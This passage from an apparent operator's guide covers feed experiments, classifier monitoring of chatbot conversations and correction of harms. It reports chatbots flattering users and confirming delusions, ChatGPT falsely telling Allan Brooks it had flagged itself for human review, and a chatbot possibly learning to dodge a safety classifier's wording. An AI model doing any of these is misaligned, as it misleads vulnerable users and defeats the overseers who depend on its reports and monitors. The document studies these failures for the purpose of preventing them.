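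The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. The changes probably explain less of the gap than this, because the drop began on election day and overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently, and their before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the changes from that of other events. Their criticism still weakens any claim that Facebook's normal algorithm reduces misinformation. It is less relevant to polarisation, because nobody has shown that polarisation would have changed under the normal algorithm.

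People involved disagree about how open Meta was about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News, Meta said it had been forthcoming about them. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed them, although Meta had announced them publicly.

An operator has the same problem whenever colleagues change the product during a long experiment. It should log each change, its date and the groups it affected, and report results separately for the periods before and after any large change. It can also keep a third group on a fixed version of the feed.

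### The YouTube experiments

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided recommendations with 8,883 people in four studies, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the three main studies, participants watched a first video and then chose each of the next ones from four recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned them to a balanced recommender, which offered two videos from each side, or a slanted one, which offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

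With the slanted recommender, the share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. It changed opinions in only two groups, both in one study of the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had first seen a conservative video became 0.05 points more conservative. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and making the sequence increasingly extreme had no detectable effect compared with keeping it constant.

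Liu and colleagues overstate the strength of their work in calling it the most credible test of algorithmic polarisation to date. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, and the two recommenders differed by only one video in four. The smallest shifts the main studies could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04 points on the opinion scale. Assuming a plausible standard deviation of 0.25, that is 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, so some comparisons could have missed an effect as large as the one on X. The experiments count against the idea that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on a small susceptible group.

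### What could explain the different results

| Experiment | What changed | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in party loyalty or hostility |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No political change detected |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | No change in polarisation detected |
| YouTube-like site, 2021–2024 | More one-sided recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Little or no change in opinions |

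The results conflict less than they seem to. Neither test of switching off an algorithmic feed detected a change of opinion, and only the experiment on X tested what happens when people start using one for weeks.

An experiment can also miss a change of opinion by measuring the wrong outcome. Guess and colleagues were looking mainly for polarisation, while the change on X was a drift to one side. If supporters of both parties moved equally far to the right, the distance between them would stay the same and a measure of polarisation would not detect the shift. The re-ranking experiments described earlier reduced hostility to opponents, so it can change within months, but an ordinary feed may not change it enough to detect.

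The platforms also differed. Politics makes up a larger share of the content on X than on Facebook, and in 2023 X's algorithm amplified one political side more than the other. A feed that amplified both sides equally might shift individuals in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. An operator therefore cannot assume that another company's result applies to its own product.

### How many users an experiment needs

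Most opinion effects are small, so the operator has to calculate the sample size before it starts. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the effect is real and as large as assumed, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it, and if there is no effect, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two equal groups, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

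Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect to detect | Completed surveys per group | People per group at the start, with 22% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 1,400 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 8,050 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,250 | 50,300 |

The switch-on experiment on X had about 600 people per group, well below the 1,090 in the table. It could still detect a change of 0.12 SD because the researchers adjusted for party, education and other traits that predict political opinions. The published interval suggests that the adjustment removed almost half of the unexplained variation, which is equivalent to nearly doubling the sample size.

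Asking people the same question before the experiment usually helps even more. If the correlation between their first and second answers is r, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 2,260 people per group instead of 6,280. Non-compliance increases the number required. In the earlier example, where 15% of each group used the other feed, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, so the experiment needs about twice as many people.

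Large platforms have enough users to detect even the smallest effect in the table, but few users answer surveys. If 5% respond, detecting an effect of 0.02 SD without any adjustment requires inviting about 785,000 people per group. Smaller operators may be unable to detect such effects, and should say so.

### When both versions learn from the same data

Recommenders create a further problem because they keep learning during the experiment. In an ordinary A/B test, both versions train on data from all users. If the new version shows its users more accusations about the school run and they reply, the old version learns from the shared data that such posts draw replies, and shows more of them to the comparison group. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

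They found evidence of this contamination on a large commercial platform, which gave some countries an algorithm that promoted recent content. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also engaged more with the promoted content if their tastes had previously overlapped with those of people in the treated countries. Similar contamination may have affected the sleep-reminder experiment.

Contamination can hide much of an effect on opinions. Suppose a new ranking would shift its users by 0.12 SD, but 40% of that shift also reaches the comparison group through shared training. The measured difference falls to about 0.07 SD, and detecting it takes roughly 3,000 people per group instead of 1,090. Surveying more people makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be too low.

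Contamination can even make the worse version look better. In an invented example, feed A spends a tenth of its slots on unfamiliar topics. Users like 60% of its regular picks and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, or 57% overall. Feed B never tries unfamiliar topics, so if it ran alone, users would like only 45% of its picks. In a shared test, B learns from A's trials without showing any unfamiliar items itself, and users like 60% of its picks. Staff see B beat A and launch B for everyone. Neither feed is then trying unfamiliar topics, and B eventually does worse than A would have.

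Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal can happen in simplified models of recommenders. It occurs when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, sharing data does not change the expected winner. They suggest checking the result by raising the share of users on the apparent winner in steps, as companies already do when they release changes. If average performance across all users falls as that share rises, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

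Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to reduce contamination, and some companies alternate versions over time instead. Each of these methods has a drawback for experiments on opinions.

| Design | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version learns only from its own users | Less data may make both versions perform worse than they would after launch |
| Clusters | Users with similar tastes, or whole countries, get the same version | Fewer independent groups, and some leakage between them |
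| Separate users and items | Each version also has its own share of the content | Smaller choice, and people may miss their friends' posts |
| Alternating periods | Everyone gets one version and then the other | Opinions and followed accounts carry over into the next period |

Alternating between versions works better for testing clicks than opinions, because changes made in one period, such as following an activist, carry over into the next. Training each version only on its own group's data is the most direct remedy, but the groups must be the same size. If a new version learns from 1% of users and the old one from 99%, the new one may look worse because it has less data. Brennan and colleagues describe a solution in which the operator runs the experiment on two equal groups and keeps everyone else on the old version, excluded from the analysis.

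### Holdout groups

A holdout group can reveal effects that take longer to appear than an ordinary test lasts. The operator randomly chooses some users, withholds a change from them for six months or a year, and surveys them at intervals. It can also withhold a series of changes from the same users to measure the combined effect of those changes, which separate tests would miss if each effect were too small to detect.

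Users held out from a change still receive part of it indirectly if their feed uses a model trained on everyone else's behaviour. The operator therefore needs to train the holdout group's model only on that group's data. It also needs an equally large group that gets the change and has a model trained only on its own members' data. On a platform with 50 million users, setting aside 1% for each group gives 500,000 people per group. If 8% of them complete the surveys, each group has 40,000 respondents, enough to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

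People kept on an old version miss improvements, and more of them may leave, so the operator has to count departures as a result and not just as missing data. The operator should still give the holdout group urgent safety fixes and record when it did. Even a clean holdout, like any comparison between groups of readers, largely fails to measure how creators adapt. To measure that, the operator would need to compare whole countries or other communities that share little content with each other.

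### Consent

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations, but the public reaction was fierce because the researchers had treated Facebook's general data policy as consent instead of asking the users. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether participants had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out.

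The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and other defenders replied that companies change their feeds for everyone all the time, also without asking. If an untested change makes people miserable, it affects the whole user base, and the company may never find out. On this view, testing a change on 80,000 people before releasing it to 100 million is more careful than releasing it untested.

This is a good argument for testing changes that a company would release anyway. It does not justify creating a harmful version for an experiment, since nobody would otherwise have been exposed to it. It also does not justify keeping experiments secret or refusing to let people leave them.

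Asking for consent can bias an experiment's results. According to Iyer, about 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation to the 2020 election research, and 1.3% agreed to take part. These volunteers may differ from other users. Knowing a study's purpose can also change how people answer, so Gauthier and colleagues told participants that the study was about X's feed but not what the researchers expected to find.

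An operator can match the form of consent to the risk. For a minor change that it has good reason to think harmless, a clear public notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. It should get each person's consent before surveying them about their politics or mood, or testing a version that its own staff suspect of causing harm. In either case, it should set a level of harm at which the experiment stops, and exclude children and people in crisis from risky versions.

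Liu and colleagues avoided videos about white nationalism, support for the Islamic State and vaccine scepticism because of the serious ethical implications, and chose gun control and the minimum wage instead. Experiments therefore provide the least evidence about some of the content that worries people most.

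## Monitoring live use for rare and serious effects

A survey of 40,000 people can detect a tiny shift in average opinion, but if a condition affects 0.07% of users, only about 28 respondents will have it. To study effects this rare, an operator has to examine ordinary use, which for a chatbot means millions of private conversations. Staff can't read them all, and users would object if they tried. Operators instead use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. A classifier can simply be a language model with written instructions.

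### From a definition to an alert

The first six steps below draw on the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. The seventh turns a one-off study into monitoring.

1. Define the condition and its grades. Sharma and colleagues graded the potential for distorted beliefs as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe.
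2. Label examples by hand. Several people grade the same conversations separately, and staff rewrite the definition where they disagree.
3. Write the classifier's instructions and test it on labels that nobody used in writing them. In the Claude study, over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade.
4. Discard irrelevant conversations. A small, cheap model removes those that can hardly matter, such as requests to fix code. In the Claude study it kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, so slightly more than a tenth never reached the next step.
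5. Grade the rest with a stronger model, count the cases and correct the count for the classifier's errors. The result is an estimate of prevalence.
6. Summarise the flagged conversations without identifying anyone. A model describes each one, software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a summary of each group. Researchers read the summaries instead of the conversations.
7. Compare each week's prevalence with the expected level, and alert a named person if the gap exceeds a limit.

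The summaries also help researchers find classifier mistakes that the count alone would not reveal. One classifier in the Claude study was meant to flag users who treated the chatbot as an authority over them, but it also flagged users who did the opposite and ordered Claude to call them "Master".

A classifier with a fixed definition finds only problems that someone has already thought of. OpenAI also uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for harm to the user, including harm that its written rules don't clearly cover. Users apparently couldn't see some of the problems the judges found. A feed operator can apply similar methods to what each person saw in a week, for example to find the few users whose feeds have filled with extreme diet videos.

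### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues graded about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of distortion, and published their results in January 2026. The rates of severe distortion below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What could be distorted | Severe example | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs of actual distortion |
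|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,600 |

Distorted actions are the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common once moderate cases are included, so the ranking depends on the severity threshold the operator chooses. Misgrading cases by a single level can also skew the counts. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs is about five times as common as severe potential, so if the classifier graded one moderate case in ten as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the severe count. Sharma and colleagues caution that their rates are not precise.

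Most of these figures describe potential harm. The researchers compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the doctor could mislead the patient but usually doesn't. The researchers looked for evidence of actual distortion later in the same conversation. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a false belief that Claude had confirmed.

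Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. Signs that someone regretted an action appeared in about 2% of those with similar potential for distorted actions. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so. The signs also don't show that Claude was the cause, since a person who ended a relationship after talking to Claude might have ended it anyway.

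Four risk factors were associated with more potential and actual distortion. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Strong attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, dependence in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Part of the association may come from overlapping definitions, since a user who writes "tell me what to do" could score higher both for treating Claude as an authority and for handing over decisions. The topic of a conversation is a simpler guide to risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

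User ratings are a poor way to detect false beliefs. Approval was above average for flagged conversations overall. It fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. An operator who reviews conversations rated thumbs-down can therefore find some actions that users regretted, but will find few false beliefs.

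### Why the rise in 2025 is hard to explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump.

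Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Conversations on high-risk topics did become more common, but this can't fully explain the increase because rates also rose within those topics. Better models could also raise the measured rate without any increase in harm. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are distorting, or 3%. Many of the other 970 are complaints about simple errors. If better models cut those 970 to 485, the same 30 make up 5.8% of the total.

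An operator can separate some of these explanations by giving an old and a new model the same user messages and grading the replies. Any difference in the grades then comes from the models. The operator should also grade a random sample of all conversations every week, so that it doesn't have to rely on people who choose to leave ratings, and keep the grades after deleting the text.

### OpenAI's estimates

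OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts these estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
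| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each condition looks like in a conversation and had outside clinicians review them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

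OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that later ones may not be comparable. It doesn't report how often its classifiers make mistakes. Clinicians in its evaluation agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable, which affects OpenAI's claims about better replies more than its estimates of prevalence.

The estimates count people who show signs of a condition, whatever caused it, and nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, according to Platformer. The estimates also miss some people who are ill but never mention it. They cannot be compared with Anthropic's rates, which count conversations rather than users and grade the potential for distortion rather than the user's symptoms.

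Newer prevalence figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the rate had not changed, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, but neither this update nor one in May gives a new rate. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies tend to publish material suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". Publishing the same measure on a regular schedule would help, because a company could not then wait for a good result before publishing.

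Hospitals have evidence that operators lack. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first psychotic episode. Many of those affected would therefore have no past diagnosis to report, so an operator can't protect everyone by asking users about past diagnoses. The percentage alone does not prove that people in a first episode are at higher risk, because that depends on how common first episodes are among patients in general.

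### The base-rate problem

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.07% of them, or 700, show signs of psychosis or mania. The operator's classifier flags 95% of these users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,664 | 998,336 | 1,000,000 |

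Only 40% of the flagged people are true cases. The classifier rarely flags a healthy user, but there are so many healthy users that those wrongly flagged outnumber the true cases it finds. An operator that published the share of flagged users, 0.17%, as the prevalence would be reporting more than twice the true figure.

If the operator knows both error rates, it can recover the true figure with a standard correction from epidemiology:

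prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.001664 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000664 / 0.949, or 0.07%. The top of the fraction removes the expected false alarms, and the bottom mainly adjusts for missed cases.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 99.85%, the same 1,664 flags would imply a prevalence of 0.017%. At 99.95% they would imply 0.12%, seven times as much. An error in the sensitivity matters far less, since lowering it from 95% to 80% raises the estimate only to 0.083%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If its 0.07% were the share of users flagged, the classifier's specificity would have to be at least 99.93%, because a lower specificity would flag more than 0.07% of users even if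 none of them were ill.

Measuring specificity precisely enough to pin down a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would require people to label about 380,000 harmless cases. Labelling a random sample of the flagged users takes less work. If reviewers check 400 of the 1,664 and find that 40% are true cases, the operator can estimate that about 665 of all the flagged users are true cases. Missed cases are harder to find because only 1 in 28,500 unflagged users is one. Reviewers should concentrate on users who fell just short of the threshold, then weight the results to represent all unflagged users.

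Checking every message creates more false alarms among heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has nearly a 10% chance. An operator that reports prevalence per user therefore has to measure errors per user too. Otherwise, false flags could make heavy use look like a cause of psychosis.

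To find out whether the product affects prevalence, an operator can run the same classifier on a holdout group and on users of the new version. False alarms that are equally common in both groups only make the comparison less precise. Detecting a 25% rise in prevalence, from 0.07% to 0.0875%, would take about 400,000 users per group with a perfect classifier and about a million per group with this one.

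### Allan Brooks and the signals nobody acted on

Even an accurate classifier is useless if no one sees its results. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words and took 300 hours over about a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, with Brooks's permission.

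Adler used classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional use of ChatGPT and released publicly in March 2025. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. The agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

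OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers, and nobody outside the company knows whether it was running them at the time, so Adler's results don't show that it ignored a warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Adler's test also doesn't show how often the classifiers flag ordinary supportive conversations. If they flag most of those too, they could not have singled Brooks out on their own. Combining them with a simple signal such as ten hours of use a day would probably have worked better.

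Brooks's own reports failed as well. After realising what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had done so and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not do this, as OpenAI later confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to the support team, described a severe psychological impact and offered the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He tried twice more but saw no sign that anyone had understood his report.

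OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. Those improvements do not fix the reporting channel. An operator can test its channel by having staff submit realistic reports of psychological harm every month and timing how long each takes to reach someone trained to handle it. The operator should also test whether the chatbot accurately describes what it can report.

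### Alert levels and escalation

An operator needs separate alerts for trends across the product and for individuals in danger. For trends, suppose the operator samples a million users a week and expects 1,664 flags, as in the example above. Chance alone would give the weekly count a standard deviation of about 41.

| Alert | Example of a trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | More than 1,746 flags in a week (2 SD above normal) | Within three days, an analyst checks for changes in the classifier, the news and the mix of users |
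| Investigation | More than 1,786 flags (3 SD), or two notices in a row | Within a day, trained reviewers check a random sample of flags, and analysts compare the holdout group |
| Emergency | Reviewers confirm a rise beyond the operator's limit, or several serious injuries involve the same feature | The head of safety decides the same day whether to withdraw the change, and records the reasons |

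If prevalence did not change, chance would trigger a notice about once a year and the 3 SD limit about once in 14 years. True prevalence would have to rise by about 18% for an average week to reach the 3 SD limit. With a sample of 100 million users, a rise of about 2% would be enough. Actual figures vary more than chance predicts, because exams, holidays and frightening news all affect what people talk about, so the operator should set its limits using data from past weeks.

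When monitoring flags an individual user, the response should depend on how certain the operator is and how much harm a mistake would do. Even if only 40% of flags are correct, the chatbot can become more careful, stop endorsing the user's theory and suggest talking to someone they trust, because a user flagged by mistake would experience little more than an odd reply. Sending the police to the wrong person's home could be traumatic or even fatal, so it needs much stronger evidence.

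OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of this kind for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, and a small number of cases go to deeper investigation. If staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. It may also alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis lines. Brooks threatened nobody, so a chain built around violence might never have reached him. An operator also needs a way to escalate cases where a user's delusions are getting worse.

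Human review makes flags far more reliable. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases in the example and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, 649 people remain flagged, and 92% of them are true cases. But about 100 of the original 700 true cases are missed. With 900 million weekly users, the same classifier would flag 1.5 million people a week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 6,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

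Operators can reduce the load by having a language model check each flag several times. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a model that judged each dialogue five times for signs of a one-sided emotional bond, with three thresholds for combining the verdicts. The model sometimes detected signs as early as the user's first message. But the test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude. Even if a model raised no false alarms on 30 harmless dialogues, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, almost a hundred times the rate in the example. Five verdicts from one model are also less informative than verdicts from five people, since the model may make the same mistake each time.

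### User reports and follow-up surveys

Reports can reveal problems that no classifier was built to detect. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these emails first drew OpenAI's attention to the new behaviour. They arrived a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

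People who still hold a false belief will not report it as a harm. In the Claude study, most users who had acted on a distorted belief continued to believe it. An operator should also accept reports from relatives, friends and doctors, and have trained staff read them. The operator cannot reveal a user's conversations in reply, but it can check whether similar reports are becoming more common.

Follow-up surveys can help to link potential harm to actual harm. The operator can ask people whose conversations were flagged, and people who had unflagged conversations on similar topics, whether they later regretted what they did. Surveying both groups provides a comparison and avoids telling anyone that a program has judged them vulnerable. If 12% of the flagged group and 5% of the others report regret, flagged conversations end badly more often. The gap could still come from differences between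 the people in each group, and those who suffered most may not answer. Operators should offer people in an acute crisis help instead of a survey.

### When the classifier itself changes

A rise in flags may come from a change in the classifier rather than in users. If the classifier's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.85%, it will flag about 500 more healthy people per million. An operator that still corrects for the old error rate would report a 75% rise in prevalence, from 0.07% to 0.12%, even though the true prevalence had not changed.

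Errors can change because the operator updates the model behind the classifier, because users adopt new slang, or because a new feature brings in a different kind of conversation. Each cause needs its own check:

- Run every new version of the classifier on a fixed set of labelled conversations. This detects changes in the software but not in how people talk.
- Label a fresh random sample each month, including some unflagged conversations. This detects changes in users' language and behaviour.
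- Run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks before switching, so that staff can connect the two series of results.
- Slip some old conversations into the reviewers' work without telling them. If their labels have changed, the human standard has drifted too.

The operator should also keep at least one classifier out of the chatbot's training. If the operator rewards the chatbot for avoiding a classifier's flags, the chatbot may learn to avoid the wording the classifier recognises while continuing to encourage the same beliefs. The number of flags would fall, and the operator would need a separate classifier or a human reader to check whether users were safer.

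### Privacy and detection

Better detection tends to require more knowledge about users. Sharma and colleagues worked with summaries and looked at each conversation separately, so no researcher had to read an individual's messages. This made the analysis less accurate, because the summaries did not always match the conversations and the researchers could not follow anyone from one day to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. Following users would help to detect these patterns, but it would also create a record of people's worst moments.

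OpenAI has tried a compromise called "safety summaries", which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to later ones. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about suicide could affect how the chatbot treats someone for weeks. As of May 2026, the notes covered self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover a delusion like Brooks's unless it involved one of those risks.

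Users have reason to doubt assurances about who reads their messages. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. A user deciding whether to mention suicidal thoughts may not care that the purpose was model improvement rather than safety monitoring. If people stop confiding in a chatbot for fear of being read, they may lose a source of help, and the operator loses the signals it hoped to find.

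Operators have a strong case for collecting data about the whole product, since they can estimate how common an effect is, or notice that a new version is doing harm, without knowing any names. They can delete the text after grading it and discard summaries that cover only a few people. Identifying individuals requires a better justification. A serious and immediate danger to someone's life can justify it, but a strange theory or a strong attachment to the chatbot usually can't, and the chatbot can respond differently to these users without anyone at the company learning who they are. Asking users in advance also helps. In early 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they might need support, so users can decide while they are well enough to do so.

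## Correcting a harmful effect and checking the correction

When monitoring or an experiment shows that a product is harming people, the operator has to stop the harm quickly and also remove its cause, and one change rarely does both.

### Where a correction can act

The times below are rough estimates for a large operator.

| Where it acts | Feed | Chatbot | How soon it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
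| Objective | Train on later regret as well as clicks | Stop rewarding thumbs-up ratings | Weeks to months | Retraining, and any new faults that the new target encourages |
| Ranking or routing | Demote hostile posts | Send sensitive conversations to a safer model | Hours to days | Classifying every post or message, and possibly some engagement |
| Model behaviour | Go back to an earlier ranking model | Change the standing instructions, roll back or retrain | Hours for instructions, a day for a rollback, weeks for retraining | Lost improvements, and distress among attached users |
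| Interface | Turn off autoplay | Suggest breaks, show helplines | Days | Annoyance, for an effect that may be small or go the wrong way |
| User's controls | Offer a chronological feed | Let users delete memories or choose a tone | Days, but only for people who use them | Effort for users, and no help for those who don't see a problem |

Changing a system's objective addresses the cause of a harmful effect but takes the longest. If a feed spreads accusations because its ranking formula favours posts that get replies, a pop-up asking people to be kind doesn't change the formula. The operator can demote the accusations immediately, then lower the weight on replies once it has tested the new formula.

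### Moving hostile posts up or down

The best-tested correction to a feed is reordering its posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans without needing X's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy from either side, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

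After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers ran two week-long trials. In one, they pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. Each trial had a randomly chosen control group whose feeds stayed unchanged.

| Compared with an unchanged feed | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
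| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the trial (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two trials support each other because opposite changes had opposite effects. Neither estimate is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in warmth after the trial runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the benefit could be close to zero. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had no larger effect than adding a quarter more. The inserted posts may have been especially provocative, or the result may be due to chance.

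Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their figures don't support their suggestion that any effect would be small. In the trial with fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but a real 16% drop in likes would be large enough to matter to a company.

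The larger experiment by Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes work for months and on several platforms. Its five rankings covered Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers:

- One promoted posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- One did the same and also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced political posts with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.
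- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

Together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by only 0.027 SD. Those that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect, while those that also demoted toxic posts reduced hostility by 0.042 SD. The two versions did not differ significantly, so this is only weak evidence that demotion matters. The rankings also raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on well-being or support for political violence.

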